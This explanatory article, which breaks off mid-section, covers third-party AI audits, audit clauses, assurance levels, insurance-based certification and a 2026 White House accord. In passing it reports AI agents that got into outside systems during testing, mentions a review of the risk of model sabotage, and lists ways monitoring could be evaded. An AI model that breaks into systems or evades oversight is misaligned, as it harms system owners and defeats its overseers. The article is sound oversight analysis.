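# Third-party AI audits and audit clauses: access, independence and who checks the auditors

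## What an AI audit is and what an audit clause does

An AI audit is a check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor bases the findings on evidence and reports them. An audit clause is a term in a contract or a law that gives someone the right to inspect or test an AI system and its records, or to send someone else to do so. Auditors depend on such clauses because much of what they need to see is private, such as the training data, the log of the system's decisions and the memo in which a manager approved the system.

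In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains. They focus on the companies that train the most capable general models. They doubt that publishing more information would be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

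People who ask for AI audits do not all want the same thing, and the vocabulary makes this hard to notice. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, found that people often use auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) interchangeably. One person may want a company to show that it follows a fixed set of rules, while another may want measurements that could later support a discrimination claim, and these tasks need different tools.

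### The parts of an audit

Suppose a city buys software that ranks housing-benefit claims by fraud risk, so caseworkers know which to investigate first. The city council wants an audit. What would the audit have to contain?

The standard list of an audit's parts comes from ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft of the guide that the International Organization for Standardization issued in final form in May 2026. Criteria are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence with. They can come from a statute, a contract or the company's own policies. In the city's case, the contract might cap the rate at which the software wrongly flags honest claimants. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a related vocabulary, points out that the auditor needs the criteria before starting in order to know which information to collect.

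The scope of an audit specifies which offices, activities and period it covers and, for software, which version. Evidence is verifiable information relevant to the criteria. Auditors generally work from samples because their time and money are limited, and how they choose the sample affects how far anyone should trust the result. A finding records whether the evidence meets a criterion, and the report combines the findings into a conclusion. ISO also asks that the report disclose any serious obstacles the auditors met and any disagreement they could not settle with the auditee, the organisation under audit.

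An audit also needs someone to read it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the accounting profession's international rules for this kind of work. Its *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013) requires at least three parties: the practitioner who does the checking, the party responsible for what is checked, and the intended users of the report. The responsible party may be one of the users but ordinarily cannot be the only one. If the software vendor commissions a test and does not share the result, the test may be very useful to the vendor, but the council cannot rely on it.

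An evaluation tests what a system can do or how it behaves. An engineer who runs 10,000 old claims through the fraud software and counts the errors is doing an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit once someone compares the error rate with the contract's cap and reports the result to the council. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes outside assessors who confirm a developer's own tests, test its safety claims by other methods, or add expertise and capacity that the developer lacks. Supplying extra capacity is closer to hired help than to an audit. The Forum notes that its account leaves out AI auditing in the broader sense.

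Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements. An auditor can report a failure, but a certifier issues a certificate only after deciding that the evidence shows the requirements are met. ISO/IEC warns that this statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

A government inspection may involve the same interviews and log files as an audit, but an inspector acts under public authority and needs no contract. The inspector's agency can often impose a penalty, while most auditors can only report what they find.

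This usage is not universal. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for checks of the technology and uses "assurance" for checks of technology and process together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Accountants usually reserve the word for financial statements, and IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) treats an audit as one kind of assurance among several. A vendor's claim that its product "passed an audit" therefore means little unless the reader knows whose definition the vendor is using.

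### Who does the checking

In a first-party audit, the vendor checks its own product. In a second-party audit, the customer checks the vendor, as when the city sends its own staff to examine the fraud software. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither the vendor nor the customer; a certification body is the usual example. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) uses the same division.

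An audit's category depends on who controls the auditor. ISO/IEC counts an internal audit as first-party even when an outside consultant carries it out, provided the consultant acts for the company and under its control. By the same reasoning, a specialist firm that acts for the city and under its direction performs a second-party audit, however expert the firm is. Much of the auditing that audit clauses in purchasing contracts allow must therefore be second-party.

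The auditee commonly signs a contract with a third-party auditor and pays it, so the numbering also doesn't depend on who signed a contract. One of the main disputes about AI audits is whether the fee gives the auditee a kind of control over the auditor.

Regulators don't fit neatly into the scheme. ISO classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party, but ISO/IEC gives regulators that enforce consumer-protection law as an example of a second party, on the grounds that they represent users.

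### Models, systems and companies

An auditor also has to choose what to examine. To audit a model, a specialist might test whether it gives usable help with making a biological weapon, and compare the answers with the limit its developer has set. An audit of a deployed system also covers how the system is used. For the city's software, the auditor would look at real claims, the score the city has chosen as its trigger for an investigation, and what caseworkers do when they see a high score. To audit a company's practices, an auditor might check whether a developer followed its own written procedure before releasing a model, by reading the minutes and interviewing the staff who took part.

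A good result for one of these does not carry over to the others. The fraud model could do well in every test and still cause harm because the city set the trigger too low, or because caseworkers take each flag as proof of guilt. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They apply the point to supply chains too, arguing that if a firm builds its product on another company's frontier model, an audit of that firm is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited.

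### How much confidence a clean report gives

ACCA, a professional body for accountants, and the accounting firm EY noted in a 2025 paper that some AI assessments end in an explicit opinion while others only summarise the steps the assessor took. Accountants, who have already had to deal with this difference, use "assurance" to mean the justified confidence a report gives its readers, and they offer it at two levels.

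Under IAASB rules, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The practitioner then states the conclusion in positive form, as an opinion that the company has complied with the law in all material respects, where "material" means large enough to matter to the reader. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The practitioner then states the conclusion in negative form, that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the company failed to comply.

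For reasonable assurance about the fraud software, the auditor might have to re-run a large sample of claims, recalculate the error rates and trace the logged scores back to real cases. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the vendor's engineers, read their test results and follow up anything strange. Both could end in a clean report, and a council member skimming the last page might not see the difference. Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty because it depends on samples, judgement and evidence that is usually persuasive but not conclusive.

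New fields tend to start with limited assurance, the weaker grade. According to the IAASB, most jurisdictions that require assurance of companies' sustainability reports, or plan to require it, are starting with limited assurance and intend to move to the higher grade later. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

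Some reports offer no assurance. In what accountants call an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the practitioner agree on a list of steps in advance, and the practitioner reports the factual findings without drawing a conclusion. The IAASB tells practitioners to keep the words "assurance", "audit" and "review" out of such reports where they could mislead readers. If Bogen's description of the vocabulary is right, AI testers have no comparable practice.

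Each of these products is limited by its scope, whatever its grade. Where good criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, IAASB allows an engagement on that aspect alone, but the report may then have to make clear that it does not cover the rest. For example, a clean report might conclude, with reasonable assurance, that the fraud software wrongly flagged men and women at equal rates in the version the city ran in March. It would not support any conclusion about nationality or disability, about the April update, or about whether the city should rank claimants at all. Accountants have less practice with changes like the April update. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those stop holding.

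### What an audit clause does

Legislation often gives public audit offices the right to inspect an AI system. A customer or private auditor usually needs a contract term, or a law that contains an equivalent one, to get that right. The audit clause sets out who may inspect the system, what they may examine, how often, and what they may do with the results. A short clause in the city's contract might let the city, or a firm of its choice, test the software and read its decision logs on thirty days' notice.

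The clause therefore limits what the audit can conclude. A right to send in test claims and read the scores supports weaker conclusions than a right to inspect the model's inner workings. Accountants' rules show what should happen when access is too limited. If the auditee's restrictions keep necessary evidence from the practitioner, the IAASB does not permit a clean conclusion, and the practitioner must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. The practitioner also may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because the evidence needed for reasonable assurance was unavailable.

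Frontier AI has few settled terms of this kind. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers give outsiders access to private information, they typically do so through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An audit clause also only permits an audit, so the city still has to decide to use it, find a competent auditor and pay them.

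### Accountability, and the auditor's place in it

People usually want audits because they want accountability. Writers on algorithms tend to borrow their definition of it from the political scientist Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor need not be punished, but without the possibility of consequences it is only volunteering information.

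*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies this account to machine learning. *LAAF* (2026) adapts it for applications built on language models and adds the condition that the relation holds only when every element is present. Someone must answer to someone else, on the basis of evidence, with consequences. Bovens argues that publishing information helps but does not amount to accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what is published.

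An audit supplies evidence and an expert judgement of how that evidence compares with the criteria, but it does not supply the obligation to answer, the forum or the consequences. In the city's case, the contract obliges the vendor to answer, with the audit clause as part of that obligation, and the council is the forum. Consequences such as withheld payment or a cancelled contract exist only if the contract provides for them and the council is willing to act. Public audit offices have long worked under this limit. Bovens notes that they can question an agency and expose waste, but usually cannot enforce their recommendations and leave that to parliament. A private auditor whose report goes only to the vendor's management is in a still weaker position, because no outside forum sees the evidence.

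The evidence link has its own problem of regress. The council relies on an auditor because it cannot judge the software itself, but for the same reason it is poorly placed to judge the auditor, so someone else must. One answer is accreditation, in which a higher body attests that an auditor is competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Both answers leave the question of who checks the accreditor or the board. The regress has to stop either at an institution that people accept on other grounds, such as an elected government or a court, or at evidence that readers can test for themselves.

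## The case for audits required by law

People who want the law to require AI audits usually argue first that companies should not grade their own work. A frontier developer now largely decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release, and it makes money if it releases the model. Brundage and colleagues see two problems with this arrangement. The developer's staff may fail to foresee how a new model will go wrong, partly because a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Safety staff also come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

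Much of the evidence ought to stay secret, so publishing it for everyone to judge wouldn't solve the problem. Details of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could help that person build one, a description of a safeguard helps people get round it, and training methods are valuable trade secrets. The secret share may well grow, because a developer might use its most dangerous systems only inside the company, where no outsider can try them as a customer. If the public can't see the evidence and shouldn't have to take the company's word, someone the public trusts has to look at it on the public's behalf.

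There is some evidence that outside testing helps. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But this testing was voluntary, so it doesn't show that the law should require it.

Supporters of a legal requirement need an argument about the companies that would refuse a voluntary audit, and Brundage and colleagues give one. Buyers can't easily check a safety claim, so a careful developer pays for an audit while a careless rival makes the same claim for less. Customer pressure also has little effect on a company that isn't trying to win customers, and the paper gives the developer Safe Superintelligence as an example. An accident at the least careful company could also set back all the others, as the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear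 power.

Even so, the paper recommends that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, but does not recommend a general legal mandate. It treats an industry-wide duty as a hedge in case market pressure is too weak, and says that such a duty could burden developers without a matching gain in safety. Private firms would do most of the auditing under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight.

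### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a third party using deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. One such claim might be how much computing power went into a training run. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The proposal is mainly for developers that keep their model weights private (weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it). It leaves out firms that only build products on someone else's model.

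Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The design does not cover slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI.

The audit covers the whole company to guard against abstraction errors, which are wrong inferences from one part to the whole. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, and an auditor who tests its best-behaved public chatbot may learn little about an internal research model with wider permissions. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still carry it out when other software splits the job into small steps. A company may also guard its public service well but its stored weights badly, and a thief who steals the weights can run the model without filters.

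Auditors would also examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Records of how computing power was used can reveal undisclosed training runs or internal deployments. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what they stood to gain from it, helps an auditor decide how much to trust it.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit like this could take three weeks or go on for years. Brundage and colleagues call the four grades on their scale AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They define black-box access as sending a system inputs and seeing its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity, and gray-box access falls between the two. They stress that the cost figures are very uncertain.

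| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with some safety filters on or off; the model's written-out reasoning; a few internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
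| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Gray-box access to key systems, with safeguards removed; samples of training logs; computing, incident and decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; policies that staff don't follow in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Developers closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
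| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised chips | Pilots at the leading companies |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in cryptography | Later pilots; perhaps one day checking a US–China agreement |

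At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them.

Auditors try to detect deception only at AAL-3 and above. Deception is hard to detect because a serious breach can leave very little trace. An employee might switch off a safety feature or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers and keeping a strict account of computing power, so that a secret training run would leave a gap in the records.

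In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They say the first AAL-1 audits include one in which METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. They admit that some other fields would not call work at this level an audit.

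This weakens the argument about companies grading their own work. Part of the case for requiring audits is that companies have a motive to mislead, but a law that took effect now could realistically demand only audits that catch mistakes and carelessness. Such audits would still be valuable for a product this powerful, though they wouldn't help someone who suspects the company of lying.

### Who is asking for it

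Miles Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank whose donors include some current and former employees of frontier companies. AVERI wants frontier auditing to become effective and universal. It works on detailed standards, tools that make audits cheaper, and incentives for companies to take part. It doesn't plan to do the audits itself, apart from some pilots.

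Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that the case for legally required audits doesn't depend on believing that AI is unusually dangerous. Electricity and the internet both gave rise to industries that manage their risks, and few people in those industries expected catastrophe. He also charts how much outside scrutiny various technologies have received over time, and finds that it tends to rise either sharply after a deadly accident or slowly over decades. The chart is weak evidence because he got the scores by asking AI systems for them, and he tells readers not to take the details too seriously. He is more cautious than others on his side about government approval before deployment, which he thinks will "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI".

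Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have more power than that. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that he used to favour laws that only made developers disclose their safety practices, because nobody yet knew the risks well enough to regulate them precisely. He now thinks the risks have arrived, citing the hacking abilities of his company's model Claude Mythos Preview. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the US. A qualified third party would have to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

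Anthropic's proposed Advanced AI Framework (2026) would require each large developer to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including any disagreement with the report's main claims. Its only other obligation would be to protect confidential information. The framework doesn't settle how the blocking power should work. Under one option, a government agency could act only on specific grounds, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. It could not act on its own opinion of the danger, and it might have to ask a court for the remedy.

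Under this plan, the evaluator gets the unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to questions. That looks closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2 on the Brundage scale. An audit this deep can justify blocking a model if the evaluator finds something alarming, because the evaluator has seen the danger directly. But the reassurance from an audit that finds nothing still depends heavily on what the company chose to disclose.

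OpenAI came to support audits required by law in September 2026. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, reported that the company called for such rules after some of its own AI agents "went rogue"; models from several developers had got into outside systems during testing. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He endorsed four California bills, two of them about independent assessors and AI auditors, and said the company had changed its mind on some of the four. Six days later, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, he supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. OpenAI had never before backed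 a federal mandate of this kind.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would give the government less power than Amodei proposes. Its central requirement is an evaluation by CAISI before release. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI could not stop a release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's power to constrain developers would therefore depend on how many staff CAISI had.

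### What the companies stand to gain

Lehane openly acknowledges that audits could increase adoption, since people won't adopt a technology they don't trust. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer with a good audit could win government contracts more easily, show a court that it had taken reasonable care, and get insurance that some insurers now refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Shah notes, and investors presumably like a clean audit report.

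A federal law might also replace a collection of state ones. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors promise uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the toughest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. A company might reasonably expect a federal mandate to require little that it doesn't already do.

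There is evidence against the most cynical reading, at least for Anthropic. In June it urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Under its framework, complying with the federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits. The plan also doesn't look like a way to shut out small rivals, since it covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. The company would probably mind the delay and the exposure of its secrets more than the fee.

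### How far the comparison with other industries holds

Financial audit is the closest parallel to an AI audit. A company's lenders, investors and suppliers can't each go through its private books, so one auditor does it for all of them under a duty of confidence. Many parties also rely on a frontier model, including customers, insurers and government agencies, and few of them could test it competently even if the developer gave them access. Businesses also have working methods for showing secrets to outsiders. In mergers, for example, "clean teams" study confidential files but take no part in decisions the files might improperly influence.

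Aviation supports the claim that an industry can want its own regulation. Brundage and colleagues recall that aviation leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft would never reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Lehane says much the same about AI. But a legal duty to be checked does not by itself stop a company from checking its own work. Before the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, too much of the safety certification was left to the manufacturer.

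Product safety gives mixed support for a mandate. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation, to certify their goods because buyers avoid goods without a trusted mark, and this can work without any law. But the US did not require medicines to be approved before sale until after a drug called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people in 1937. Supporters of AI audits want them required before a similar disaster happens.

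The comparison with financial audits is weakest on criteria. Accountants have detailed rules about what counts as revenue, while Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria. Existing laws mostly require a developer to have a safety policy, but often specify little about its contents. An auditor may then only be able to check whether the company did what it promised, and a company could pass by promising very little. One proposed remedy is for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how to stay below it. Someone would still have to measure the risk, which is the difficult part for something like a model's contribution to a biological attack.

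AI systems also change much faster than the things other auditors examine. A financial auditor reports on a year that has ended. An aviation firm must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers update their systems far more often, and there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new check. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, examining each major release or incident as it happens, and leaving daily behaviour to automatic monitoring. Anthropic asks for a new risk report at least every six months, which the independent evaluator must publicly review. A model released just after one review could therefore be in use for months before the next.

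## The case for audits by contract, certification and voluntary agreement

The main reason for leaving audits to buyers, insurers, standards bodies and the companies' own pledges is that these arrangements can change faster than a law. A law that requires audits must give auditors criteria to check against. Tests of AI may be too immature for that, and a statute can keep a poor test in force for years. A buyer can change a contract at the next renewal, and a standards body can revise its criteria between audits.

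Few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, as the Frontier Model Forum reported in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They design their studies differently, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare. It is also not always clear what a test measures. A high score on a quiz about pathogens might mean that a model could help with a biological weapon, or only that it knows general microbiology. Hacking exercises might measure skill at puzzles better than skill at attacking real systems. If a legislature had written the pathogen quiz into law in 2025, developers would have had to keep preparing their models for it, and auditors to keep checking the scores, even after biologists found a better test.

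The Forum represents the companies that a mandate would bind, so it has a motive to stress how unready the field is. But Brundage and colleagues, who want universal frontier audits, also concede that good criteria are missing. The argument counts mainly against writing specific tests into law. A legislature could require an audit and let another body choose and update the tests.

In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a bill that would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency before doing assessments under state law, even though the bill did not require anyone to have an audit. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing, the Chamber called the register premature because there were no objective standards or professional framework for judging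 an auditor's quality. It warned that a register without them would encourage uneven audits and breed distrust. The committee advanced the bill by 11 votes to 2.

A weak auditor could use a place on a state register as an advertisement. But if nobody can judge an auditor's quality, as the Chamber assumes, private buyers can't either, which is also a problem for audits by contract. The bill's author had accepted an amendment requiring auditors to document their claims about how well their methods work, which would at least have given buyers something to compare.

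### How an insurer would use an audit

Someone who loses money when an audit is bad has a reason to demand a good one. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers can fill this role. Their example is Philadelphia in the 1700s, where tightly packed wooden houses kept burning down. Homeowners couldn't assess their own risk and didn't bear the full cost when a fire spread. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer, which encouraged building in brick, spread fire-prevention practices and improved the firefighters' equipment.

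Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents (AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions). Insurance Journal (2025) reported Kvist's claim that private insurance unlocked every major technological leap, including flight. Flight is a weak example, because aviation leaders asked for federal safety rules in 1926.

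Suppose the city that bought the fraud software now buys an agent that answers calls about local taxes and can issue refunds. The vendor wants insurance against wrongful refunds. The insurer needs to know how often people will try to cheat the agent, how often they will succeed, and how much each success will cost. An audit can help estimate the success rate. If testers try 5,000 tricks and 10 work, the rate is 0.2%. If the agent takes 500,000 calls a year and 1% of callers try to cheat it, there will be 5,000 attempts and about 10 wrongful refunds. At $300 each, the expected loss is $3,000 a year. The insurer adds its costs and a margin to get the premium.

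If a later test finds a success rate of 2%, the expected loss rises to $30,000. The insurer can then raise the price, stop covering refunds, or require the vendor to fix the agent to keep its cover. A regulator might take months to do as much. The calculation assumes that the testers' tricks are about as good as the callers', which the insurer could check only as claims came in.

Insurance gives much weaker protection against losses the insurer won't have to pay. If the agent wrongly tells a resident that she owes money, and she pays without complaining, the insurer loses nothing. The insurer's losses also stop at the policy limit, so it has little reason to fund tests for a catastrophe that would cost a thousand times that amount. Fire insurance worked in Philadelphia partly because a burnt house is an obvious loss and its owner will make a claim.

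### How SOC 2 and AIUC-1 fit together

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, joined AIUC in offering what the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The review combines SOC 2, an established examination, with AIUC's newer certification, AIUC-1.

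In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems against the AICPA's published criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). For the city's vendor, the accountant might check who can open the taxpayer database and whether former staff still have access. These checks would not show whether a caller can talk the agent into a refund. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover such risks, which AIUC-1 is meant to address. According to ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas.

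*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process. The vendor first chooses which agent to certify, usually the riskiest if it has several. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, then help the vendor add whatever is missing. Next, AIUC attacks the agent. Kvist told VentureBeat that testers try thousands of times to make a customer-service agent say something racist, pay an undeserved refund or leak another customer's data. Finally, an auditor accredited by AIUC examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sigman says most organisations finish in four to eight weeks.

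The certificate lasts 12 months, but the vendor has to repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the AI vendor Fin. This limits how long an old result can mislead. If the city's agent passes in March and the vendor changes the model in April, the next test is due by June.

AIUC also updates the standard itself every quarter. Accountants move more slowly, but they too can change their criteria without a legislature. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reported that the AICPA is taking comments on a revision of the SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027. So far this supports the argument about speed.

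A buyer still has to read the certificate closely. Zeltser points out that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor can choose what to call an agent and which tools and data the audit covers. Some of the safety and society requirements call for judgement, and a vendor can meet them with documents alone. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

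Unusually for a certifier, AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that lenient certification would lose them money, because AIUC would bear losses on certified agents. This does distinguish AIUC from a rating agency, but how much it matters depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps and how many certified vendors buy its insurance. Comparing insurance claims from certified and uncertified agents would provide much better evidence than either argument, and an insurer is well placed to collect it.

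The accredited auditor gives some protection, because AIUC doesn't make the final judgement alone. But the vendor chooses the auditor, and has a growing number to choose from. The first that AIUC accredited was Schellman, the assessment firm where Sigman works. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its accreditation in November, and the British standards body BSI lists AIUC certification among its services. More auditors should mean lower prices and shorter queues, but they also make it easier for a vendor to find a lenient one. Zeltser says that auditors promising "fast and easy" work have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

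### The White House accord

Customers and their insurers have little say over a model that a developer uses only inside the company. A pledge by the developer can cover that model. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from President Trump's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control they agreed to:

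1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also ensure that its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
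4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

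The companies set no dates in September, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The December list includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which appeared in the September reports.

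The list doesn't name an auditor or set a date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that hasn't started the audit. The minimum standards aren't due until a month later, so a company could hire an auditor before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

Even so, the accord got six of the most important AI companies to promise outside audits without waiting for Congress. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is a good reason to add an outside auditor and a board committee to the internal team, but also to worry about a scheme in which executives can presumably choose the auditor and miss an inconvenient deadline without a legal penalty.

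### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai imagines an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, tests only within it and issues a favourable report, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator might even have helped design the controls it tested.

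Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do the work. But readers can check the gap she describes by looking for the definitions in the accord, which fits on one page.

Her test also raises doubts about a scheme she calls a promising step, the pairing of SOC 2 with AIUC-1. According to her own employee, Sigman, AIUC helps vendors close the gaps in their controls and then tests the result. A separate auditor makes the final decision, but bases it partly on those tests.

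The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may supply the missing definitions, but the companies under audit would then be writing the rules for their own auditors. A buyer or insurer could write stricter rules into its contract, for example by refusing any auditor that has sold the developer other services in the past three years. A large insurer or a defence ministry might get a frontier developer to accept such a term. The city probably could not, because it is the more dependent party.

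## The case against relying on auditors the company hires

A buyer as weak as the city can't bargain for a stricter auditor, but a government could impose one by law or send its own staff. Some critics object that a private auditor checks the company against rules the company wrote, and they want public inspectors to enforce public standards instead. Other critics worry that people may stop looking for problems after an audit and end up less safe. That worry applies to public inspectors too, because people can also trust them too much.

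### Rules the company wrote

A developer that writes its own safety policy can pass an audit by promising very little, for example to give its model an easy quiz about pathogens before each release.

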